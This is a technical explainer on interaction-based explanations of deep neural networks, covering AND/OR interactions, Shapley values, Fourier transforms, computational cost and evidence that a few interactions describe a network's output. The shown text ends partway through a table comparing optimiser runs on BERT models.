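# Cutting the cost of explaining deep networks through interactions between inputs

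## What an interaction is and why finding all of them is expensive

An interaction-based explanation describes a deep neural network's output on one input as a sum of effects. Each effect belongs to a set of input variables, such as a few words of a sentence or a few patches of an image, and measures what those variables contribute jointly, beyond what smaller groups of them contribute. These explanations are a branch of explainable AI, where the most common tools score each input variable separately, for example by how much a word raised or lowered a sentiment score. Separate scores are enough for a model that adds up independent pieces of evidence, but in a deep network the effect of one word often depends on which other words are present, and single-word scores cannot show that.

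The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, in which groups of players earn a joint reward and the problem is to divide the credit. Lloyd Shapley published a score for single players in 1953, and work by John Harsanyi in 1963 supplied one for groups. In *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) treated a network as such a game, with the input variables as players and the output score as the reward. An input with n variables has 2^n subsets, each with its own interaction, and they said that computing them all was impractical. They instead compressed the interactions within a chosen group of words into a single number. Later work has also tried to get around this problem, and methods that try to recover the individual effects differ mainly in what they assume or leave out to reduce the computation.

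### Masks and the value function

All of these methods run the network on altered copies of one input. A variable is a unit that is kept or replaced as a whole, such as a word, a sentence or an image patch. A mask is a choice of which variables to keep. Every other variable takes a baseline value, which should carry no information. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) give variable i its own value if it belongs to the kept set S, and the baseline value r(i) otherwise.

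What counts as uninformative depends on the data. For text, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) suggests a padding token or a fixed embedding vector (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced words in film reviews with the placeholder that language models use for unknown words. According to *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), zero and the average over many inputs are also common baselines. For the same network and the same sentence, a different baseline gives different outputs on the masked inputs, and so different interactions.

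The value function v(S) is the network's output when only the variables in S keep their own values. It must be a single number, but most networks produce many, so the analyst picks one. In classification, this is usually the logit of a class, the raw score before conversion to a probability. For text generation, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, first had the model answer the complete prompt, then measured how probable that same answer was under each masked prompt.

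Each evaluation of v takes one model call, meaning one run of the network on one masked input. If N is the full set of variables, v(N) is the output on the intact input and v(∅) is the output when every variable has its baseline value. The other 2^n − 2 masks set some but not all of the variables to their baseline values. A second sentence has its own value function, so it needs a new set of model calls.

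### AND interactions

Chen and colleagues define the interaction of a set recursively: take the output when the mask keeps exactly that set, and subtract the interactions of all its smaller subsets. Whatever remains is the effect of the whole set acting together. For the empty set there is nothing to subtract, so I(∅) = v(∅). For one variable the rule gives I({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅), and for two variables it gives

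I({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

The last term comes back with a plus sign because the two subtractions before it have removed the baseline output twice. Carrying the recursion through for larger sets produces the same alternation of signs:

I(S) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(L).

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, which is also the order of the interaction. The formula has a simple inverse,

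v(T) = Σ over S ⊆ T of I(S),

so the output on any mask T is the sum of the effects whose sets lie wholly inside T. Removing a single member of S switches the effect I(S) off, hence the name AND interaction. (Mathematicians call the same quantity a Möbius coefficient, and game theorists a Harsanyi dividend.) Li and Zhang illustrate it with the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" jointly contribute the meaning "calm down". With any of the three masked, that contribution is gone.

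No other assignment of AND effects reproduces the outputs on all masks. The inverse formula gives 2^n equations in 2^n unknowns, and one can solve them in order of subset size, starting with the empty set, then single variables, then pairs, and so on. Each equation determines exactly one new unknown. The complete list of interactions therefore contains the same information as the complete list of masked outputs.

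An OR interaction is an effect that appears when the mask keeps at least one variable of a set. For example, in a review that contains both "boring" and "disappointing", keeping either word is enough to produce their shared negative effect. OR interactions can also reproduce every masked output by themselves, and a mixture of the two kinds can give a shorter description than either kind alone.

### A double negative, worked by hand

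*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) analysed the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" with a version of the language model BERT that scores the sentiment of film reviews. The full sentence scored +0.98, but masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

A simplified version with round numbers is small enough to work through completely. The variables are "never", "fails" and "impress", and the output is 0 when all three are masked. "Never" and "fails" each score −1 alone, but together they score +2. "Impress" adds +1 whatever else is present. These rules determine the outputs on all eight masks. The last column of the table gives the Fourier coefficients, a second way of writing the same function, which comes up below.

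| Set of words | Output v | AND interaction | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| never | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| fails | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| impress | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| never, fails | +2 | +4 | 1 |
| never, impress | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | +3 | 0 | 0 |

For the pair "never" and "fails", the formula gives 2 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = 4. The two words' separate effects add up to −2, but together they score +2, and the interaction is the difference. For all three words, the formula uses eight outputs and gives 3 − 2 − 0 − 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 0, so the three words together add no effect beyond those of the smaller groups.

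Four non-zero numbers are therefore enough to reproduce all eight outputs. The output in any row is the sum of the numbers whose words are all unmasked. With "never" masked, only "fails" (−1) and "impress" (+1) remain, so the output is 0. With nothing masked, the output is −1 − 1 + 1 + 4 = 3.

### What the Shapley value does with an interaction

The Shapley value is the best-known score for single variables. When all n variables start masked and are unmasked one at a time, unmasking variable i changes the output by some amount. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all n! possible orders.

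There is a shorter route through the AND interactions. Suppose first that v consists of a single interaction, with effect I(S) on the set S. As the variables come in, the output stays put until the last member of S arrives and then jumps by I(S), so that last member collects the entire effect. Over all orders, each member of S is last equally often, and each therefore collects I(S)/|S| on average. Variables outside S collect nothing. Since every value function is a sum of such single-interaction functions, and averages of sums are sums of averages, the general result follows:

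Shapley value of i = Σ over sets S that contain i of I(S)/|S|.

In words, the members of each interaction share it equally.

In the example, "never" gets its own effect of −1 plus half of the pair's +4, for a total of +1. "Fails" gets +1 in the same way, and "impress" gets its own +1. Averaging over orders also gives "never" +1, because it changes the output by −1 in the half of the orders where it comes before "fails" and by +3 in the half where it comes after.

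So all three Shapley values equal 1, which hides the double negative. A network that simply counted one point for each of the three words would also output 3 on the full sentence and have the same Shapley values. But when "never" is masked, the counting network's output drops to 2, while the example network's drops to 0. Kang and colleagues use the same sentence in *SPEX* and report that single-word methods in general credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment and miss that the credit belongs to the pair.

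The Shapley value is still valid for the narrower question of how to divide the total fairly among single variables, but the division discards information about which variables acted together. Interaction indices keep more of this information by scoring sets of variables up to a fixed size.

### The Fourier transform

AND interactions are one way to rewrite the list of masked outputs. Several of the faster algorithms use another, the Fourier transform for functions of on-off variables, also known as the Walsh-Hadamard transform. In the sign convention of Butler and colleagues, the Fourier coefficient of a set T and the formula for getting the outputs back are

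F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ over S ⊆ N of (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S),

v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N of (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T).

The factor (−1)^|S∩T| is a parity function, equal to +1 when the mask keeps an even number of the variables in T and −1 when it keeps an odd number. F(∅) is therefore the average output over all masks, which in the example is 4/8 = 0.5. For a single word, F is the sum of the outputs without the word minus the sum with it, divided by the number of masks. The four outputs without "never" sum to 0 and the four with it sum to 4, so its coefficient is (0 − 4)/8 = −0.5. A negative coefficient on a single word means that keeping the word raises the output on average, here by 1. For the pair "never" and "fails", the outputs sum to 6 over the masks that keep both words or neither, and to −2 over the masks that keep exactly one, so the coefficient is (6 + 2)/8 = 1.

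Converting between the two descriptions takes no further model calls. Butler and colleagues list the conversions, among them

I(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ over sets S that contain T of F(S).

This gives 4 · 1 = 4 for the pair and −2 · (−0.5 + 1) = −1 for "never" alone, as in the table.

The AND and Fourier descriptions contain the same information, but AND interactions are easier to read. One AND effect on five words spreads over 32 Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of the five, so a function with a short description in one form may need a long one in the other. The Fourier description is less sensitive to errors. A tenth-order AND interaction adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, and if each output has an independent error of similar typical size, the combined error is typically about 32 times as large. A Fourier coefficient averages outputs, which shrinks such errors. Kang and colleagues chose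 the Fourier transform for *SPEX* for this reason, after an earlier algorithm built on AND interactions had failed in practice because it amplified noise.

### Two costs

Computing every interaction of one input takes two steps. The first is to run the network on all the masks, which requires 2^n model calls. The second is to turn the 2^n outputs into interactions by addition and subtraction.

Computing each interaction separately takes more arithmetic than the number of masks suggests, because an interaction of order k sums over 2^k outputs. Over all sets, these sums have 3^n terms, about 3.5 billion for n = 20. A fast transform avoids the repeated work by handling one variable at a time. It uses the fact that the interaction of S together with a further variable i equals the interaction of S when i is always present, minus the interaction of S when i is masked. Li and Zhang list this property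 among the axioms of the AND interaction.

The algorithm starts with the table of outputs and makes one pass per variable. In the pass for variable i, it takes each set that contains i and subtracts the current entry for the same set without i. With only the words "never" and "fails", suppose the entries are 0 for the empty set, −1 for each word alone and 2 for the pair. The pass for "never" changes the entry for the pair to 2 − (−1) = 3 and leaves "never" at −1. The pass for "fails" then changes the pair to 3 − (−1) = 4. After n passes, which take roughly n·2^n steps in total, every entry is an interaction. The Fourier transform works the same way, with a sum and a difference in place of the single subtraction.

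For a long time nobody improved on that count for the Fourier transform. Alman and Rao (2022), in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms From Matrix Non-Rigidity*, found the first saving, a factor of 23/24. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that about √n·2^n operations are necessary and sufficient in the standard model of linear circuits, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of n. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that a transform of a million numbers (almost exactly n = 20) would gain a factor of four or five at best, before counting the constants that the theorem leaves open. He expects very little to change in practice.

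This matters even less for explaining networks, because running the network takes far more computation than the transform. At n = 20, the fast transform does about twenty additions per mask, while a language model with a billion weights does on the order of a billion multiplications for each token it processes. The table below is for a hypothetical network that handles 1,000 masked inputs per second.

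| Variables n | Model calls 2^n | Arithmetic steps n·2^n | Time for the model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 21 million | 17 minutes |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^32 | about 4 × 10^19 years |

Finding every interaction is easy with ten variables and feasible with twenty if the network is small. With forty, the model calls take about 35 years, and even a paragraph of text has about a hundred variables. Faster hardware helps little, since doubling the speed allows only one more variable. This is why Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, picked ten words or phrases from each prompt and ten patches from each image. Kang and colleagues also remark in *Learning to Understand* that nobody could interpret the 2^8000 coefficients for a prompt of 8,000 words, even if a computer could produce them.

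### Why no method escapes the worst case

For an arbitrary function, no choice of masks can give the same answer with fewer runs.

Suppose a method has run every mask except one, T. The outputs it has seen don't constrain v(T), because an arbitrary function can take any value there. Changing v(T) by δ changes the AND interaction of every set that contains T, including the full set N, by δ or −δ. It also changes every Shapley value, and it changes every Fourier coefficient by δ/2^n in magnitude. A method that skips T must therefore give the same answer for two functions whose correct answers differ. Choosing each mask based on earlier results does not help, because v(T) can still take any value. *Learning to Understand* (Kang et al.) makes the same point and adds that computing exact Shapley values is no easier in the worst case.

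Random sampling doesn't solve the exact problem either. Suppose a function outputs 1 for one of the 2^n masks and 0 for all others. With 100 variables, a million random masks have a probability of about 10^−24 of including the right one, and all the misses output 0, so they don't help locate it. The samples would still give an accurate estimate of the average output, which is practically zero. But they would give the wrong interactions, because the AND interaction of every set that contains all the variables kept by the right mask has size 1.

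There is good evidence that a small number of interactions often accounts for nearly all of a trained network's output. But this has to be established by measurement because it doesn't follow from the algebra. Any method that uses fewer than 2^n model calls must either assume something similar about the network or answer a narrower question. It may assume that most interactions are close to zero, or that large ones involve few variables. To narrow the question, it may vary ten words and hold the rest of the prompt fixed, or estimate averages within a margin of error.

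Computing only low-order interactions takes far fewer model calls. An AND interaction of order k depends only on the 2^k masks that keep nothing outside its set, so any single pair takes four calls, however long the input is. All AND interactions of up to two variables among 100 words take 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 calls, or a few seconds at the speed assumed above. However, each of those masks keeps at most two of the 100 words, which makes the input unlike any normal text, and effects that need three or more words never appear. One more call, on the intact input, is enough to compute the sum of the missing effects, but not to tell which words they belong to or whether large positive and negative effects have cancelled.

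## Why a few interactions can describe a network's output

Methods that skip most of the masks usually assume sparsity, meaning that a few interactions account for nearly all of v. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, gave a theoretical reason to expect sparsity. They proved a bound on the number of large AND interactions for any network that meets three conditions. The conditions concern only how the output responds to masking, so the bound doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

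### Three conditions on the masked outputs

Let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be the change in output relative to the fully masked input. Let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all masks that keep exactly m variables. With ten words, for example, ū(3) is an average over 120 masks. The conditions are:

- Order limit: every AND interaction of more than q variables is zero, for some q smaller than n.
- Monotonicity: ū(m) never falls as m grows.
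- Polynomial lower bound: for some constant p > 0, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

The constant p measures how quickly the score falls as variables are masked. On average, masking half the variables leaves at least half of the score if p = 1, but may leave only a thousandth if p = 10.

Ren and colleagues argue that the conditions are normal for a well-trained classifier. An AND interaction among 100 words would vanish if any one word were masked, and they regard such an elaborate pattern as a sign of overfitting. Monotonicity applies only to averages, so a single word may still lower the score. The polynomial bound reflects people's expectation that a classifier will recognise partly hidden objects.

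The conditions are sufficient for the theorem, but a network can have few interactions without meeting them. In the double-negative example, the average outputs for zero, one, two and three words are 0, −1/3, 2/3 and 3. The average falls between zero words and one, which violates monotonicity, yet four interactions describe the function completely.

### From averages to a bound

The proof groups the interactions by order. Let A(k) be the sum of all AND interactions of order k, with positive and negative effects offsetting each other. A random mask that keeps m of the n variables includes any given set of k variables with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Hence

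ū(m) = Σ over k of [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A(k).

In the double-negative example, A(1) = −1 and A(2) = 4. The formula gives ū(2) = (2/3)·(−1) + (1/3)·4 = 2/3, as it should.

The order limit leaves only q unknown totals. Writing the formula for m = n − q up to m = n gives q + 1 equations, and Ren and colleagues show that these determine the totals uniquely. Monotonicity keeps the averages at or above zero, and the polynomial bound with m′ = 1 gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1). From this they derive that A(k) grows roughly like n^(p+δ) · ū(1). The correction δ depends on the totals themselves, so n and p alone do not determine the bound.

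A small total can still hide many large effects of opposite sign. The proof therefore needs a measure of cancellation, η(k), which is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. Each salient interaction, with an absolute effect of at least τ, uses up at least τ of that absolute sum. So the number R(k) of salient interactions of order k satisfies

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

Unless cancellation is extreme, this number grows like a modest power of n, while the number of possible sets of order k is C(n,k). In the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the exponent p was around 0.9 to 1.5, so n^p is between 8 and 32 for ten variables. In a small network they trained to judge whether a string of ten digits contained an odd or even number of ones, p was between 9.9 and 19.7. Even the lower value makes n^p about 8 billion, so the bound is useless for a function with 1,024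 interactions.

The theorem has a practical limitation for anyone trying to save model calls. Ren and colleagues point out that sampling some masks of each size is enough to estimate the averages, and with them monotonicity and p. But η(k) depends on the absolute effect of every interaction of order k, since |A(k)|/|η(k)| is the sum of those absolute effects. Calculating the bound from a measured η(k) therefore requires computing every interaction, which is what one hoped to avoid. For a long input, the theorem makes sparsity plausible but does not certify it.

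### The 2026 version with two criteria

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues restated the result in *Mathematical Principles* for AND and OR interactions together. They dropped the order limit, kept monotonicity, and replaced the polynomial bound with a smoothness condition. They scaled the outputs so that v(∅) = 0 and v(N) < 1. The smoothness condition requires the gain from unmasking one more variable to change by at most C/n from one step to the next, on average over masks, where C is a constant.

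Their bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M / (η · ε).

Here ε is both the salience threshold and the largest error allowed on any masked output. M is the smallest sum of absolute order totals, over AND and OR interactions, for which the totals reproduce all the average outputs to within ε. The cancellation coefficient η is now a single number for the whole input, equal to the sum of the absolute order totals divided by the sum of all absolute effects. It is 1 if no effects of the same order and kind cancel, and 0 if they all cancel.

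Suppose the average output rises in a straight line from 0 to almost exactly 1, and ε = 0.02. Single-variable effects that add up to 0.98 match every average closely enough, and any smaller sum would be too far from the output on the intact input. So M = 0.98 and U = 49/η. If η = 0.376, at most 130 interactions can be salient. If η = 0.1, the limit is 490. If η is below about 0.024, the limit exceeds the 2,048 candidates for ten variables.

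The value 0.376 is the mean η that Zhang and colleagues measured on language models, where η was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs. Cancellation was stronger in image networks, where η averaged 0.247 and was above 0.1 for 86.9% of inputs. For the remaining images, roughly one in eight, η was 0.1 or less, so the bound in this example would be 490 or more.

M depends only on the sequence of average outputs, so the researchers could study it without a network. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random sequences that satisfied both criteria and took the 95th percentile of M. This value was small compared with the number of possible interactions, so a small M is typical of such sequences. But about one in twenty has an M above that value, and real networks may not produce each sequence as often as a uniform draw would.

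### Counts on about ten variables

Ren and colleagues tested their theorem on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension passages. They had each language model predict the next word of a sentence while they masked different subsets of ten meaningful words and left the rest unmasked. They discarded sentences for which the model predicted a word like "the" or had low confidence. An interaction was salient if its strength exceeded 5% of the strongest one's. The table gives averages per sentence, out of 1,024 possible AND interactions.

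| Language model | Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | Salient interactions in those sentences | Salient interactions in the others | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29.1 | 42.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.7 | 79.7 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.2 | 65.9 | 184.2 |

Sentences that violate monotonicity have 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions, but still fewer than 80 on average. The number varies widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52, which is larger than the mean. The order limit hardly mattered in this comparison because Ren and colleagues set it at nine for ten variables, which excludes only the set of all ten.

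In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured more kinds of network: image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. They used ten variables, or nine for PointNet, and set the threshold for a salient interaction at 2% of the average difference between the intact and fully masked outputs. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and changed little with model size. They then predicted the output on every mask using only the 100 strongest interactions and a constant. The R² was 0.997, with a spread of 0.002 across models.

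That is a close match, but the test is fairly easy with only ten variables. Ten variables have 10 single-variable effects and 45 pairwise interactions, so 100 terms can include all of these with 45 left over. A network with only single-variable and pairwise effects would therefore pass.

Other counts are similar. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, and Chen and colleagues also found only a few strong interactions after computing all 2^n. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) repeats the three conditions and finds that a very small fraction of interactions is salient in language models. The numbers are hard to compare because the thresholds differ. A cutoff set relative to the strongest interaction shifts whenever that one effect changes, unlike a cutoff set relative to the total change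 in output.

Interactions seem to stay sparse when the input units are larger. Ren and colleagues enlarged the regions in images of handwritten digits from 3×3 to 5×5 and 7×7 pixels, and most interactions remained close to zero.

Training has more influence. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed several networks from their random initial weights. Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. There are also more sets of medium size, since ten variables form 252 sets of five but only 10 sets of one. Early training shrank the medium- and high-order interactions almost to zero and strengthened the low-order ones. Later, interactions of increasing order returned at about the time the gap between training and test loss began to widen.

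Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, can have a similar effect. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that a short initial stage removed many interactions whose positive and negative effects cancelled. Prolonged fine-tuning added new high-order interactions whose effects again largely cancelled. The sparsity bounds are therefore weakest for overfitted networks, because their interactions are of higher order and cancel more.

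### Tests with up to twenty variables

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues tested both sparsity and low order on inputs that were larger but still small enough to run the model on every mask. They used ten inputs for each of three tasks: diagnosing breast cancer from 20 measurements, predicting the sentiment of film reviews with 17 to 19 words, and answering multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences. The diagnosis model was a set of decision trees, and the other two were language models of the BERT family.

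For each input, they fitted a sum of AND effects to the outputs by least squares. To test whether low-order effects were enough, they allowed all sets up to a given size. To test whether a few effects were enough, they allowed a given number of sets, starting with the smallest and breaking ties at random. R² approached 1 with a few thousand terms in all three tasks, and low orders were enough in nearly all cases. Nineteen words have 1,160 sets of up to three words and 5,036 of up to four, so a few thousand terms reach roughly order four. Those terms are about 1% of the 524,288 possible sets. The reduction is smaller for the passages, because 15 sentences have only 32,768 sets.

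This procedure may overstate the number of terms needed, since it adds every small set before any larger one, including small sets with no effect. But it can also make a function look lower in order than it is, because least squares adjusts the low-order terms to fit part of a missing high-order effect. For example, if an output is 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, its only nonzero AND interaction is between the two words. A least-squares fit with only a constant and single-word terms gives −1/4 for the constant and 1/2 for each word, with an R² of 2/3. The exact single-word interactions are both zero, and predicting from them gives an R² of −1/3. A high R² for low orders therefore means that a good low-order approximation exists, but the exact high-order interactions may still be large.

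### Sparsity depends on the description

The number of interactions also depends on whether one writes the output in terms of AND effects, OR effects or Fourier coefficients. The table gives the number of non-zero terms, including any constant, for three simple functions of d variables (d ≥ 2).

| Output | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all d variables are present, otherwise 0 | 1 | 2^d − 1 | 2^d |
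| 1 if at least one is present, otherwise 0 | 2^d − 1 | 1 | 2^d |
| +1 if an even number are present, −1 if odd | 2^d | 2^d | 1 |

An example with three variables shows why the second function needs so many AND interactions. Each variable alone gives an output of 1, so each has an effect of +1. Any two together also give 1, so each pair needs an effect of −1 to correct the double count. With all three present, these effects add up to 3 − 3 = 0, so the triple needs an effect of +1. In general, each non-empty set of variables has an effect of +1 if its size is odd and −1 if its size is even. With ten variables there are 1,023 such effects, all equal in magnitude, so no threshold can shorten the list by removing the smaller ones.

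Ren and colleagues acknowledge this case, giving the example of a network that recognises the sky if at least one of many patches is blue. They suggest treating the sky as one concept and removing its effect before looking for AND interactions. Allowing OR interactions does this with a single term.

The third function is the parity function on which the Fourier transform is built. Its AND interaction on a set of size k is (−2)^k, so the interactions grow in magnitude with order and reach 1,024 for ten variables. Adding OR interactions does not help much, because parity's OR interactions are also dense.

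A search for large Fourier coefficients can miss a single AND effect, because each of the effect's coefficients can be very small. If the effect has size 1 and involves ten variables, each coefficient is about 0.001.

The choice of description matters much less when orders are low. An AND effect on three variables becomes eight Fourier coefficients, a Fourier coefficient on three variables becomes eight AND interactions, and an OR effect on three variables becomes seven AND interactions. If no term involves more than three variables, a list of K terms in one description has at most 8K terms in another. Low order therefore carries over between descriptions more reliably than sparsity does. Evidence of sparse AND interactions also supports using an algorithm that works with Fourier coefficients, as long as the interactions have low order.

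### How much of the sparsity comes from the fit

A serious objection to the AND-OR counts is that they are low partly because the fitting procedure was designed to find a short list of effects. Ten variables have 1,024 masked outputs but about 2,048 AND and OR coefficients, so infinitely many combinations of effects reproduce the outputs exactly. The procedure picks the combination with the smallest sum of absolute effects, which favours sparse solutions, and it may also miss each output by a small amount.

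Still, the procedure can only find a short description if a good one exists. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, any fixed choice of 100 interactions would explain about a tenth of their variance on average. Even the best of the more than 10^170 possible choices would almost certainly fall far short of an R² of 0.997. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore reveals structure in the network's outputs, though the division into AND and OR effects depends partly on the procedure.

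AND-only results have no surplus coefficients, because 1,024 outputs determine exactly 1,024 AND interactions. The counts from Ren and colleagues in the table of language models are AND-only, but they adjusted the outputs to remove what they considered noise. They chose the adjustments to make the interactions sparse, and each output could change by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the intact and fully masked inputs.

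These adjustments of up to 4% can change an interaction by much more. A fifth-order interaction adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so the adjustments can change it by up to 32 × 4% = 128% of the full difference in output. They can't do this independently for every interaction, because all the interactions are computed from the same 1,024 outputs. The counts establish that some function within 4% of the network on every mask has only about 30 to 80 salient AND interactions on average, which is enough for an explanation that tolerates errors of that size.

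The tests by Kang and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence against the objection. They used only AND effects, without a sparsity penalty or any adjustment of the outputs, and still needed only a few thousand terms. This is many more than the 10 to 80 counted in the AND-OR studies, but the inputs had up to twice as many variables, and the procedure included small sets whether or not they mattered.

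### Longer inputs

Running every mask soon becomes impractical beyond about twenty variables, so the evidence for longer inputs is less direct. Ren, Zhang and colleagues summarise the earlier theorem as a bound that grows like n^ξ/τ, with ξ usually between 1.9 and 2.2. Going from 10 to 100 variables would multiply the bound by 79 to 158, while the number of possible sets would grow about 10^27-fold. This extrapolation assumes that ξ and the amount of cancellation stay about the same on longer inputs, and checking the cancellation would require the complete list of interactions.

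The alternative is to search for a sparse set of interactions and test how well it predicts masked outputs. Kang and colleagues did this for film reviews of up to 38 words. A 38-word review has about 275 billion possible masks. For sentiment and for cancer diagnosis, now with 30 measurements, their sparse AND interactions reached a much higher R² than Shapley values with the same number of terms. For the multiple-choice questions, the interactions performed about as well as the best single-sentence scores. Kang and colleagues think this is because one sentence usually contains the whole answer, which leaves little for interactions to explain.

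But random masks are a poor test for high-order interactions. They keep each word with probability one half, so an AND effect on 20 words is active on about one mask in a million. Such an effect could determine the output on the intact review and still leave R² on random masks almost unchanged. Comparing the prediction with v(N) would expose the error and takes only one more model call.

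## Exhaustive extraction over a few chosen variables

The simplest way to keep 2^n manageable is to keep n small. An analyst picks about ten words from a prompt, leaves the other words in place as fixed context, and runs the network on all 1,024 masks of the chosen words. This approach produced most of the counts of salient interactions in the previous section. Because it covers every mask, it doesn't rely on the interactions being sparse. However, the analyst has to choose the right words for the question.

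Li and Zhang set out the procedure for AND and OR interactions in 2023. Chen, Lou and colleagues refined it in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (2024). The description below mainly follows *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which applied the procedure to language models.

### Scoring the masked prompts

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, the prompts were the beginnings of sentences from financial texts and Wikipedia. If a prompt had more than ten words, the researchers removed those with little meaning, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, and drew ten of the rest at random. Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, so masking a word meant replacing the embeddings of all its tokens with a baseline vector.

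The value function is the log-odds of a target token, the token whose prediction the analyst wants to explain:

v = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2 and 0.99 gives about 4.6. The researchers were comparing pairs of models, so they chose the token with the best combined ranking in both.

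The choice of score affects which interactions exist. Suppose two words each multiply the odds of the target token by nine, starting from even odds with both masked. The log-odds are 0 with neither word, 2.2 with either one and 4.4 with both, so the words do not interact when the score is log-odds. If the score is probability, the values are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.988, and the interaction is 0.988 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.31.

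Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended the score from one token to a whole answer in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, a study of small models that learn to imitate larger ones. For each reference answer, they took the geometric mean of its token probabilities and converted it to log-odds. The geometric mean prevents a long answer from scoring lower just because it multiplies more probabilities together.

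### Dividing each score between AND and OR

The procedure next divides the score on every mask T into a part for AND interactions to explain and a part for OR interactions:

u_and(T) = 0.5 · (v(T) − ε(T)) + γ(T),

u_or(T) = 0.5 · (v(T) − ε(T)) − γ(T).

The number γ(T) shifts some of the score from one part to the other, but the two parts always add up to v(T) − ε(T), where ε(T) is a small correction that the procedure treats as noise.

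The AND interactions follow from u_and by the usual formula. For OR interactions, the formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · u_or(N∖L),

where N∖L is the mask that hides exactly the variables in L. This is the AND formula with keeping and masking swapped. The minus sign makes the effect positive when the presence of a variable raises the score.

An optimiser then adjusts all the values of γ and ε to make the sum of the absolute AND and OR effects as small as possible. For example, suppose that a review scores 0 when "boring" and "disappointing" are both masked and −1 when either or both are present. With no noise term, three possible divisions are:

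| Division of the score | AND effects (each word; pair) | OR effects (each word; pair) | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the AND part | −1; +1 | 0; 0 | 3 |
| Half in each part (γ = 0) | −0.5; +0.5 | 0; −0.5 | 2 |
| All in the OR part | 0; 0 | 0; −1 | 1 |

The optimiser would choose the last division, which describes the two words as substitutes. No division can do better, because all the AND and OR effects are active on the intact input and must therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is −1 here.

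Finally, the analyst keeps the effects whose absolute size exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of the strongest effect. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, a prompt typically had 50 to 150 salient interactions out of about 2,000 candidates.

### The noise term

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* limits the correction ε(T) to 1% of |v(N) − v(∅)| in either direction. For example, if masking all ten words lowers the log-odds from 6 to 1, the optimiser can move each score by up to 0.05.

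The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because a trained network gives the same output each time it processes the same masked input, apart from rounding differences. The noise term absorbs small variations in the scores that a short list of interactions cannot reproduce and that high-order interactions would magnify.

The limit differs between studies. Li and Zhang suggested 5%, and described the choice as a trade-off between matching the network closely and keeping the explanation short. Chen and colleagues used 2%, as did Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, which studies how removing some of a network's weights changes its interactions. Zhang and colleagues also used 2%, but of the average difference over all inputs. That rule is looser for inputs on which the chosen variables have little influence. If the average difference is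 5, each score can be off by 0.1, which is 10% of the difference for an input where masking changes the score by 1.

### Different starting points, different interactions

Minimising the sum of absolute effects does not always produce the same list of interactions. Chen and colleagues ran the optimiser twice on the same sentences and network, starting from different random values of γ, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each kind.

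| Network | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

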